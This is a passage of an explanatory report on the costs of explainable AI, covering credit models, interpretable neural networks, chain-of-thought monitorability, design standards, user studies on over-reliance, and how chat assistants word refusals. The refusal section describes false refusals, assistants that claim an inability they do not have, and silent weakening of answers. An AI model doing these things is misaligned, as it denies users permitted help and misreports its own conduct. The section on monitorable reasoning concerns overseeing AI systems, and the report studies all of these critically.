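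In the East African data, people with at most primary education were 32 percentage points more likely to fall in the opaque region than people with more schooling. The gap between rural and urban people was 18 points, and there was almost none between men and women. An average accuracy figure would not show these differences. They should be interpreted with some caution, because the model predicted who had a bank account rather than who repaid a loan. The ratio is also more likely to classify low estimates as opaque, so an estimate of 0.05 counts as opaque with a correction of only 0.03. Still, any lender considering a hybrid should check which groups receive the opaque decisions.

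Choosing among interpretable models also takes testing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, the best methods were usually explainable boosting machines, which are additive models that can fit curves, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For sorting cases into two classes, such as loans to approve or decline, there was no stable ranking. The properties of a dataset did not predict which method would perform best, so a lender has to try several on its own loan applications.

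Some newer opaque models for tabular data, pretrained on other tables, now beat carefully tuned decision-tree methods on a standard benchmark, so comparing only with XGBoost may understate how much performance the lender would give up.

### Language and images

Engineers cannot build a chatbot or a tumour detector from a points table, so for these tasks they choose between an ordinary neural network and one modified to be easier to understand.

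One modification, the concept bottleneck, makes the model first predict concepts that people understand and then base its answer only on them. To identify a bird, for example, it might predict "grey wing" and "short beak". A person can inspect the concepts and correct any that are wrong. However, the model cannot use information that the concepts leave out, and *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that these models are often less accurate than opaque ones. Early versions of the method also require experts to label the concepts, which is expensive.

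Engineers can recover some accuracy by letting other information pass around the bottleneck. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with such a side channel. Its developers trained it to keep concept information out of the channel and to rely on the concepts as much as possible. Without such precautions, the concepts may no longer be the real reasons for the model's output. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that some designs bypass the bottleneck and are accurate but unfaithful. It proposes having one model describe the image in words and a separate model classify the image from that description alone.

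Concept models have also grown. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts, and describes earlier designs as much smaller. Users cannot review that many concepts, so the benefit to them depends on whether the software can pick out the few that mattered to an answer.

A second modification makes the network sparse. In an ordinary language model, nearly every unit connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the learned strengths of these connections, to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. When a sparse and an ordinary model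 predicted text equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. One circuit, which determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or double quotation mark, had only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

With the total size fixed, removing more weights made the model easier to understand but less capable. Gao and colleagues call these sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models did better on both measures, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a possible route to models that are both capable and interpretable. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand also took about a day of a researcher's work.

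Later work has examined smaller parts of models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be understood individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that too much pressure to be readable turned units that should have detected something into constants, which were very easy to read but carried no information. A change to the training restored both readability and quality, though this was shown only in single runs of models with 125 million parameters.

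For the software company, none of this yet offers a replacement for the model behind its chat assistant.

### Readable reasoning

The company can more easily use the reasoning that many models write before answering. Keeping that text readable may also reduce performance, but researchers measure readability in different ways. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the text from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). The two scores are separate, so reasoning can be legible even if it is confused, and can have full coverage even if it is in a foreign language.

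*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and changes of direction, and tests whether a weaker model can continue a half-finished text. The two approaches can give different results. Cutting a text from 40 steps to 10 makes it shorter, but if the missing steps mattered, the text covers less of the reasoning.

There is no reliable figure for how much performance a model loses when its reasoning is kept readable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied monitorability, roughly how much the reasoning reveals about how the model reached its answer, and found only a weak and variable link with ability. The two rose together in some models and subjects, but in others one rose as the other fell. One small model became highly monitorable after training on instruction-following but lost substantial performance. That result is a reason for caution,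 but it can't be used to estimate the loss, because the choice of training data could have caused both changes. To find out how much performance its own models lose, a company has to measure both ability and readability after each round of training. Google's accident, described in section 6, is a reason not to use the readability scores in training.

### Computation, delay, privacy and security

"Explainability is expensive" can refer to several costs, which fall on different people and at different times.

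*Computation* can increase during training or with each explanation. Billa and colleagues found an "interpretability tax": methods that search for especially compact models took significantly longer to train. A lender that retrains twice a year can let the search run overnight. A post-hoc method requires extra computation for every explanation. If it has to run the model 2,000 times for each one, explaining decisions to 20,000 declined applicants would take 40 million runs. A small credit network could finish these quickly, but for a chat assistant, explaining one answer would take as much computation as generating 2,000 answers.

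*Delay* matters when a user is waiting for a reply on a screen, but hardly at all when the reply comes by letter. At 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, an assistant that generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning keeps the user waiting 20 seconds. A separate 150-token explanation takes 1.5 seconds, and the company can avoid that delay by generating the explanation only on request.

NIST notes that explainability can involve trade-offs with privacy as well as accuracy. Some interpretable models explain a decision by pointing to similar past cases. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. This raises no privacy concern when the photographs show birds, but a credit model built the same way might tell an applicant that she resembles a particular borrower who defaulted. The lender could use invented or averaged borrowers instead, though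 the explanations would then reflect the model's reasoning less accurately.

*Security* covers both copying a model and gaming it. Many fear that applicants will manipulate a model they understand. Rudin answers that a good score should be hard for applicants to raise without becoming more creditworthy. This holds when the score rewards paying off debts, but not when it uses the card balance on the day of the application, which an applicant could lower briefly with money borrowed from a friend. Publishing that rule would expose a weakness, but averaging the balance over several months is probably a better remedy than keeping the rule secret.

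Understanding a model also helps people find its faults. Gao and colleagues worked out how one sparse model counted brackets and correctly predicted that long lists would cause errors. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. An attacker could use this kind of knowledge, but engineers can also use it to test a system before release.

### The break-even for the credit model

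Suppose the lender tests two models on the same 10,000 applications. The opaque model gets 800 wrong and the interpretable model gets 840 wrong. Loan officers then review some of the decisions. The interpretable model's reasons help them notice when a decision was based on a wrong figure, so they correct 60 of its errors but only 15 of the opaque model's.

| | Opaque | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
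| Wrong before review | 800 | 840 |
| Corrected by officers | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong after review | 785 | 780 |

The less accurate model ends up with slightly fewer errors. If officers correct *a* errors with the interpretable model and *b* with the opaque one, the interpretable model is better when

840 − a < 800 − b, or a − b > 40.

The break-even point is 40 extra corrections, the difference between the models' error counts. With 45 extra corrections, the margin is only 5, so the lender should check how reliable each number is.

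Officers also make mistakes. If they overturn 10 correct decisions by the interpretable model and 3 by the opaque one, the net corrections are 50 and 12. The difference drops to 38, which leaves the opaque model with 788 errors and the interpretable one with 790. The lender therefore has to count the decisions that review made worse and run a trial with its own officers, since people do not always use explanations well.

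The gap of 40 is an estimate. Suppose the models disagree on 400 applications, with the opaque one right on 220 and the interpretable one right on 180. The standard error of the difference is about √400, or 20, so the true gap for 10,000 similar applications could plausibly be from 1 to 79. The break-even point depends on this gap, so it is uncertain too.

The comparison also depends on staffing. If the officers made their corrections while reviewing 1,000 cases, readable reasons added 4.5 corrections per 100 reviews. At that rate, the lender needs about 890 reviews to gain 40 corrections. If it cuts reviews to 800, it gains only 36, and the opaque model gives the better overall result.

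The comparison must also be fair to the opaque model. Officers who saw only its score corrected 15 errors, but with a good post-hoc explanation they might have corrected 30, leaving 770 errors. If the interpretable model's reasons reveal a fault in the data, the lender can repair the data for both models, so it should not credit that repair to the interpretable model alone.

The lender also can't identify all of its wrong decisions, because it can see which borrowers defaulted but not whether the people it declined would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally decline and see whether they repay. This would cost some money in bad loans, but without it the lender can only guess how often it rejects people who would have repaid, which is the error that hurts applicants most.

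Finally, errors differ in cost. Suppose the remaining errors divide like this:

| | Opaque | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants declined | 545 | 500 |
| Loans that default | 240 | 280 |

The interpretable model wrongly declines 45 fewer people but approves 40 more bad loans. If each bad loan costs $3,000, the extra loans cost $120,000, so the interpretable model is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong refusal is valued at more than about $2,670. The lender might lose $400 in interest on a wrong refusal, but an applicant who can't replace her car may lose far more. The result in this example depends on whether the lender counts her loss, which is the kind of question that NIST leaves to an organisation's values.

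This assumes that the lender may lawfully use either model. In the United States, that depends on whether the lender can identify the principal reasons for each refusal.

### What to put in the record

Rudin made two policy proposals. The stronger one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A lender can adopt the weaker one voluntarily, and it makes a good start for the justification that NIST asks for. NIST also wants accuracy figures to come with realistic test data and details of the method. For the credit model, the record might look like this:

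| Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Four interpretable models and two opaque ones, with the time spent tuning each |
| Test | 10,000 recent applications; the definition of "wrong"; how the lender estimated results for declined applicants |
| Accuracy | 840 errors against 800, a plausible gap of 1 to 79, and results for first-time borrowers and each age group |
| Review trial | Corrections and new mistakes per 100 reviews, and what the officers saw |
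| Other costs | Training time, cost per explanation, privacy and security findings |
| Value judgement | The cost assigned to a wrong refusal, including the applicant's loss, and the reason for the figure |
| People | Who decided, whom they consulted and who disagreed |
| Reopening | A new type of model, a change in the data, or fewer than 900 reviews per 10,000 applications |

Tuning time is included because the comparison is easy to rig. A team that spends six months on a neural network and an afternoon on a logistic regression will find a trade-off between explainability and performance on almost any data. The lender should also write down the value it assigns to a wrong refusal before it sees the results, or it may choose a figure that favours the model it already wanted.

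The software company's record will be shorter because the company has no interpretable model of comparable ability to test. It can still list the narrower tasks it considered separately, such as choosing a tax form, and report the error rates of both the language model and the table of rules from section 6.

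## Designing and testing explanations with the people who use them

The comparison in section 7 depended on how many of the credit model's errors the loan officers caught. Engineers can check whether an explanation is faithful without users, but to find out whether it helps officers overrule the model when it is wrong, they have to watch officers make decisions with it. Several standards call for this kind of testing. It is needed because experiments show that people can like and understand an explanation and still make no better decisions.

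### The design cycle in ISO 9241-210

Human-centred design starts from the people who will use a system and the tasks they need to do. Its main standard, ISO 9241-210, covers interactive systems of every kind, from vending machines to banking software. ISO reviewed the current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), and confirmed it in 2025. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023).

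The standard has six principles:

- Designers base their work on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments.
- Users take part throughout design and development.
- Evaluation from the users' point of view drives and refines the design.
- The team repeats steps until it gets the result it wants.
- The design covers the whole user experience, including training and support.
- The team combines several disciplines and perspectives.

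It also has four activities, which the lender could apply to the screen on which loan officers review the credit model's decisions.

| Activity | What it involves | Example for the officers' screen |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the context of use | Identify the users and other stakeholders, their characteristics, goals, tasks and surroundings | Officers have a few minutes per case, often with the applicant on the phone |
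| Specify user requirements | Include measurable criteria for performance and satisfaction | Officers accept at most 30% of the model's wrong recommendations |
| Produce design solutions | Turn ideas into scenarios, mock-ups or prototypes | Paper sketches of two screens |
| Evaluate the design | Assess it from the users' perspective | Officers decide past cases with each screen |

A project can start with any of the four. If officers already complain about a screen, the lender can begin by evaluating it.

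The standard recommends not describing tasks solely in terms of a product's functions. For example, "Read the list of deductions" describes a function of the lender's software, but the officer's task is to find out whether the model used a wrong figure. A designer who starts from that task may realise that the screen should show the figure next to the applicant's bank statement. The standard also recommends identifying ways someone could complete a task incorrectly. For instance, an officer could confirm a wrong refusal, and the software would still treat the review as complete.

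Another recommendation is to avoid automating whatever the technology can do and leaving the rest to people, because this is likely to produce an ineffective design. A lender divides work this way if it sends officers only the cases that the model handles badly, without asking whether officers can judge those cases any better.

The six principles in ISO 9241-210 use "should" and the four activities use "shall". An organisation can normally ignore a "should" and still conform, but to claim conformance with this standard, the lender has to identify the recommendations that apply, explain why any others do not, and state whether it followed the applicable ones. It could therefore conform without involving officers throughout the project, but it would have to state this in writing.

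Designs must be evaluated from the users' perspective, but this doesn't always require real users. Experts can inspect a design instead, which is quicker and can cover more situations. But the Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that the results become less reliable as the inspectors' knowledge and experience diverge from the users'. The engineers who built the points system know what every deduction means, so they are poor substitutes for an officer in her first month. When real users test a prototype, they should use it to carry out tasks rather than watch a demonstration.

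The standard defines usability as a combination of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. A note adds that in safety-critical and mission-critical systems, effectiveness and efficiency can matter more than users' preferences. Credit scoring is not safety-critical in the usual sense, but the same reasoning applies whenever a mistake would harm someone other than the person using the screen.

### Similar work in the NIST, IEEE and European documents

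An appendix to NIST's framework deals with how people and AI systems work together. It lists four issues that need more thought and research, so it creates no outcomes for an organisation to meet:

- Organisations need to define and distinguish the roles of people who make decisions with a system and people who oversee it.
- The biases of designers and users affect a system throughout its life, and opacity can make them worse.
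- Results vary. In some conditions a person and an AI together make more biased decisions than either would alone, and in others they do better.
- People interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their preferences, traits and skills.

A lender's officer may treat the model's score as a second opinion while her manager treats it as a decision she needs a good reason to change. A better explanation would not settle that disagreement. NIST says researchers need to study how far people have the power and incentive to challenge a system. If the lender measures officers by how many cases they close in a day, the officers have an incentive to agree with the model, whatever the screen shows.

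IEEE 7000 starts earlier, with the values a system should serve. IEEE approved it in 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). It applies to all kinds of products, including AI systems, but gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022), co-written by the standard's vice-chair, explains the process.

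The project team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each taken from a school of moral philosophy. For the credit model, the answers might look like this:

| Question, shortened | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale? | Applicants get faster decisions, but the same error can affect thousands of them |
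| How would it affect the character of the people involved in the long term? | Officers may lose the habit of judging an application for themselves |
| Which values do team members think are important enough to preserve in society? | A person who is refused deserves a true reason |

The second question is useful here because few teams would think of it while writing ordinary software requirements.

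Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of values. In their example, students in Vienna analysed a system that tracks customers inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Others, who had no list and talked to elderly customers in the shop, found that helpfulness mattered most. This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, because the groups differed both in what they read and in whom they met. The example also doesn't mean that the shop can neglect privacy. When leaders and stakeholder representatives later rank the values, they have to consider existing ethical guidelines and, according to the article, the law.

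The team then turns each value into "ethical value requirements", ideally with testable thresholds. Some of these concern the organisation rather than the software. A button that summons a shop assistant is no use if the shop has too few assistants, and officers with thirty seconds per case don't have time to use a screen that helps them find errors.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, comes closest to addressing the problem of wrong advice. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN's edition has separate subclauses on awareness of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and testing for it. Other subclauses cover help with interpreting outputs, training material for the people assigned to oversee a system, and functions that let them disregard, override or reverse an output. The draft also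 distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and monitoring continuously.

Making people aware of automation bias is much easier than showing that they resist it. An officer who passes a quiz on the subject can still approve a wrong refusal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, argues that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. A test that counts how often officers accept wrong recommendations would at least give the lender a number to discuss with an assessor.

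### Do explanations improve decisions?

According to the introduction to the TS 6254 draft, one purpose of explainability is to help users decide how much to rely on a system. An explanation that served this purpose would lead people to accept more of the system's good advice and less of its bad advice.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations do this. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI alone was even more accurate. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI by itself was right 87% of the time. A study of loan defaults showed the same pattern. In such cases people can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often, so the results don't show whether explanations help them catch its mistakes.

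Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

| Task | Questions per person | Accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a beer review is positive or negative | 50 | 84% |
| Decide whether a book review is positive or negative | 50 | 84% |
| Answer logic questions from the US law school admission test | 20 | 65% |

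Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, chosen either by LIME, the tool described in section 6, or by a human expert. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Some explanations supported only the AI's recommendation, while others also supported the second most likely answer. An "adaptive" version included support for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

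People with the AI's help did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when shown highlighted words supporting the recommended answer.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. So they became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in these averages.

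The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to spot. Seeing it fail on obvious cases may have taught participants to trust it less. If this explains the result, the same kind of explanation can help or harm depending on which mistakes the model makes.

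With the adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often in the half of the cases where its confidence was lower. This was promising, because in both sets of reviews that half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. But people's final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one themselves.

Participants were more likely to call the AI's assistance useful when they saw adaptive explanations by an expert than when they saw only the AI's confidence, although the explanations produced no significant gain in accuracy. The share rose from 57% to 70% for the beer reviews, from 49% to 65% for the book reviews, and from 45% to 63% for the logic questions. Participants' opinions were therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and a company that had surveyed its users would have chosen the expert explanations.

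These results may not apply to the lender's own staff. The participants were online workers doing tasks that needed no special training, and they were told after each answer whether it was correct. Loan officers may never learn whether their decisions were correct, which gives them less chance to learn when to distrust the model. Over-reliance could well be worse among them, although their experience might also protect them.

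The logic questions are the closest parallel to the chat assistant, because their explanations were fluent written arguments. One of the researchers wrote an argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, and a language model can likewise argue for any tax form, right or wrong. To find out whether its assistant's explanations help, the software company can give people tax questions with a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many people choose the wrong form. It should compare the results when answers are shown alone, with an argument, and with links to their sources. Asking people whether they found the argument convincing would not show whether it helped them, because an argument for a wrong answer can also be convincing.

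### Persuasion, bias and overload

ISO and IEC recognise that explanations can mislead people. Annex C of the TS 6254 draft covers concerns and limitations, under headings that include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. Testing for these problems is optional, but each is worth watching for on the officers' screen.

The experiment provides direct evidence only for *excessive persuasion*. Showing people an argument for a wrong answer made them more likely to accept it. A list of deductions could have the same effect on an officer, since "55 points for debts" looks precise even when the debt figure is wrong.

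*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. An officer who has a bad feeling about an applicant may look at the deductions, find one that fits and stop there. Similarly, if the screen highlighted only the cheerful first sentence of a beer review, a reader could easily stop before the negative ending. In a pilot study, also highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer seemed to reduce this over-reliance.

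*Over-interpretation* means reading more into an explanation than it supports. The largest deduction shows only which factor lowered an applicant's score most, but a loan officer may treat it as proof that the applicant can't afford the loan and ignore a recent pay rise in the file.

*Information overload* is a risk of showing both sides to counter confirmation bias, because it gives people more to read. Bansal and colleagues' participants were less likely to rate explanations as useful when they always covered two answers, though the ratings don't prove that anyone was overloaded. A designer who adds a counter-argument to every case should still expect complaints, and officers in a hurry may stop reading either side.

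The TS 6254 draft also defines "simulatability", which is people's ability to use the information they receive to work out the system's output in their heads. This is easy to test, but people who pass the test may still miss errors in the system's inputs. The lender's points system would do very well, since an officer can add up the deductions. But the officer could understand the model well enough to calculate 571 correctly and still not notice that the debt figure was wrong. Bansal and colleagues likewise warn that testing people on such substitute tasks can lead to different conclusions from testing the final decision.

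### What to show the loan officers

The evidence supports a few choices for the screen, with varying strength.

Showing the model's confidence has the best support, because people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than the AI on every task. The lender's score already provides part of this information. An application at 595 is much closer to the cut-off of 600 than one at 480, and the screen can make that obvious. However, the distance from the cut-off can't reveal a wrong input, so a wrong debt figure can produce a wrong decision that looks very certain.

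Paying for better-written explanations has weak support. Participants preferred the expert versions, but didn't decide more accurately with them.

Showing people both sides may reduce over-reliance when the model is wrong, but explaining only the recommended answer seemed to work better when the model was right. Adapting the explanation to the model's confidence is a sensible compromise, but so far it has changed how often people agree with the model more than how often they are right.

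The lender's list gives the figures behind each deduction, which an officer can check, as applicants can with the letter in section 2. Highlighting words in a review only shows readers where to look in a text they can already read. This is a good reason to expect better results from the list, but the experiment didn't test anything like it.

It also did not test a design in which the officer records her own decision before the software shows her the model's. This prevents her from simply agreeing with the model at the outset, though she can still abandon a good judgement once she sees its recommendation. The process takes more time, and officers may resent doing work that the model has apparently done already. The lender has to test both ideas itself.

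### A test with thirty officers

Suppose the lender has 30 loan officers. It picks 60 past applications for which staff later found the correct figures. The model's recommendation was right in 48 of them and wrong in 12, which is about the usual proportion among the difficult cases that officers review. A recommendation counts as right if it matches the decision that the points rules give with the correct figures, because the lender can't know whether the people it declined would have repaid.

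The lender assigns ten officers at random to each of three screens. All of them have the applicant's documents.

- **Score only:** the score, the cut-off and the recommendation.
- **Reasons:** the same, plus the three largest deductions and the figures behind them.
- **Check first:** the officer compares the main figures with the documents and records a provisional decision. The software then shows everything on the "reasons" screen, and she makes her final decision.

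The first two screens differ only in the explanation, so comparing them shows what it adds. Comparing the last two, which contain the same explanation, shows the effect of checking first. Officers get no feedback during the test because they seldom get any at work.

Before the test, the lender writes down what it will accept: officers should accept at most 30% of wrong recommendations and overrule at most 7% of right ones. These invented results are scaled to 100 decisions per screen:

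| | Score only | Reasons | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 74 | 77 | 75 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| Officers who call the screen helpful, out of 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Minutes per case | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Officers like the "reasons" screen most but make their worst decisions with it. With it, they accept three more correct recommendations but five more incorrect ones. Only the "check first" screen meets both of the lender's criteria, and officers like it least.

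The lender could easily miss this if it measured only overall accuracy. Each screen produces 600 decisions, so the difference between 85% and 83% is only 12 decisions. The standard error of that difference is about 2 percentage points, so it could be chance. Managers would see no clear difference between the screens and would reasonably choose the one that officers prefer. Mistaken reliance, counted separately, rises from 45% to 70%, with a standard error of about 6 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because ten decisions by one officer give the lender less information than one decision each by ten officers, but a gap of 25 points is probably still too large to be chance.

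The ranking also depends on how often the model is wrong. If officers behaved the same way but the model erred in only 10% of reviewed cases, the results per 100 decisions would be:

| Model alone | Score only | Reasons | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 91.4 |

Now "reasons" beats "score only", because there are more right recommendations to accept. "Score only" does better when the model is wrong in more than about 13% of cases. But at 10%, officers with either screen do worse than the model alone, the same pattern Bansal and colleagues found in earlier studies. The lender should therefore include the model alone in every comparison, even if the law or its own policy requires a person to review the decision.

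Review time can also affect which screen is better. At the original error rate, the model alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, so "score only" adds 5 correct decisions per 100 reviews and "check first" adds 9. In 100 hours, officers can review 1,500 cases with "score only" and about 857 with "check first", so the two screens add nearly the same number of correct decisions, 75 and 77. "Check first" is clearly better if the number of cases is fixed, but not if officers don't have time to review all the difficult cases.

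The lender could shorten the check to the one or two figures that are most often wrong, or require it only when an error would change the result. It should test again before choosing between them. ISO 9241-210 describes this kind of repeated design and testing, which costs less while the screens are still prototypes.

### Watching reliance after release

Officers who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual, and habits change over months. ISO 9241-210 recommends long-term monitoring and gives six months to a year after installation as an example of when to do a follow-up evaluation. NIST's appendix suggests that it may be useful to collect data on how often and why people overrule a system.

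The rate at which officers overrule the model is hard to interpret by itself. If it falls from 12% to 4%, the model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking its recommendations. The lender can tell these apart by having a second officer recheck a random sample of accepted recommendations without seeing the score. If the sample contains as many errors as before, the officers are probably relying on the model too much.

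## Designing refusals and the reasons given for them

A system refuses a request when it declines all or part of it, and the refusal is *false* if the system's own policy permits the request. A loan officer who distrusts a credit model can check the applicant's file, but someone whose request a chat assistant declines usually has only the assistant's message. Users can tell a false refusal from a correct one only if that message gives them something to check.

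### What the standards contain

The clearest mention of refusals is in NIST's Generative AI Profile, which suggests defining criteria for refusing queries. A software company that follows this suggestion would write down what its assistant declines, but the suggestion doesn't cover what the assistant should then tell the user. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC TS 6254 and IEEE 7001 cover decisions, explanations and documents in general, and seem to have no specific rule on refusals.

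Anything further is interpretation, including every entry in the middle column below.

| Provision | What a reader could infer for the chat assistant | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's principle of knowledge limits | The assistant should decline when it probably can't answer well | Strong, since declining is the obvious way to stay within a limit |
| Precluded uses in ISO/IEC 12792 | The company should publish the uses it refuses, and the assistant's refusals should match the list | Good for the list, weaker for the match, because the catalogue covers documentation |
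| Truthful information about causes, in IEEE 7001's definition of transparency | A stated reason should be the real one, and a weakened answer should not pass for a full one | Strong if a refusal counts as a decision |
| NIST's outcome on reporting problems and appealing | Users should be able to dispute a refusal, and the company should count the disputes | Moderate, since NIST probably had weightier outcomes in mind than a declined recipe |

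A refusal seems to count as a decision as the TS 6254 draft uses the term, since answering and declining are both possible outcomes. The difference between a rationale and a justification therefore applies to refusals too.

None of these inferences requires the company to give a reason. American law requires lenders to give declined applicants specific reasons, but the standards place no similar duty on the company. It could take on the duty itself by promising users a "why did you just do that?" function in its IEEE 7001 specification, since users could then reasonably expect the function to work on refusals.

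Developers have filled the gap with model specs, public descriptions of how they intend their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

### Competence, policy and law

The assistant may be unable to do what the user asks, the company may not allow it, or the law may prohibit it. The user needs to know which, because the next step is different in each case.

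If a photo of a tax form is too blurred to read, the user can take another. If the company doesn't let its assistant write explicit stories, a user who wants one can complain to the company or use another service. If a user wants the full text of a novel that is still in copyright, rewording the request won't help, and the company's support staff can't make an exception without a licence.

The word "can't" covers all three, so it is easy to write a misleading refusal by accident. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant in a recipe app. When a user asks for sports news, the approved reply describes the assistant's area of expertise as recipes and cooking advice. The assistant is actually refusing because of the app developer's instructions, and the model may know a great deal about sport. The harm is small, but the user could easily mistake a restriction for a lack of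 knowledge, which makes the reply doubtful under IEEE 7001's advice on misleading framing. "I only answer cooking questions here" is just as short and gives the real reason.

A system can also claim an inability it doesn't have. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a list of every week between two dates about five months apart, and the assistant replies that it can't generate the whole list, although it could. OpenAI marks this reply as a violation. When a file is too long for one message, the assistant in the approved reply states the limit, delivers the first part and offers to continue.

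OpenAI's best example of an assistant honestly declining a task it can't do involves a dog in a blurred video. The assistant tells the user that it can't make out the dog because of the blur and suggests trying again with a more stable connection. In one of the replies OpenAI disapproves of, the assistant guesses a breed.

Law and company policy are hard to separate as reasons for a refusal, because companies often set rules that are stricter than the law. A message that cites the law when only the company's rule applies is false, and it implies that the user asked for something illegal. It is safer to cite the law only if a lawyer has confirmed that it forbids the answer, and otherwise to attribute the refusal to company policy.

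### Six ways to decline

Suppose a woman asks the assistant how to unlock her late father's phone. The company forbids the assistant from giving instructions for bypassing a lock, because the assistant can't tell whether the person asking is an heir or a thief.

| Design | What the assistant does | What she learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Declines in one sentence | The request failed | The ground, the rule and any way forward |
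| Category | Adds that it doesn't help people get into locked devices | Which topic is off limits | Why, and whether her situation matters |
| Specific reason | Adds that it can't tell whose phone it is | The fact on which the rule depends | How the company detects such requests |
| Partial help | Explains phone locks in general and states that it has left out the steps | Some of the answer, and where it stops | The details of the omitted part |
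| Safe alternative | Describes how to ask the manufacturer for access as a relative | A route to what she wants | Possibly the refusal itself, if the message doesn't mention it |
| Silent weakening or rerouting | Gives a vague answer, or passes the question to a more restricted model, without telling her | Nothing about the refusal | That anyone restricted the answer at all |

A good message often combines several of these. For this user, one sentence giving the reason and two on the manufacturer's process would probably be enough.

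Silent weakening, in which the assistant withholds part of an answer without saying so, is the hardest design to defend. A user asking about phones may conclude that the assistant knows little about them, or that no better answer exists, and stop looking. The company also loses information, because people don't dispute a refusal they never noticed, and unless engineers log the restriction, the exchange will appear in its statistics as an ordinary answer.

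Rerouting isn't deceptive in itself. A company may have good reasons to send medical questions to a more cautious model, and one line on the screen is enough to tell the user.

### What users prefer

User studies mostly find that people dislike bare refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a way to classify refusals, summarises earlier work. Wester and colleagues found in 2024 that people often thought brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative or redirecting ones. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than replies that gave safe general information but withheld the harmful details.

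*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. A language model wrote all five replies to each query, and 480 people judged 3,840 query-reply pairs. Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. The users' intentions made very little difference.

The study's results don't show that companies should use partial compliance everywhere. In the study, partial compliance means giving general information that nobody could act on, with no statement such as "I'm sorry, I cannot". *Let Them Down Easy!* describes the effect as an "illusion of compliance". By the standards of the table above, this is silent weakening. Some people may have liked these replies because they didn't realise the system had refused them.

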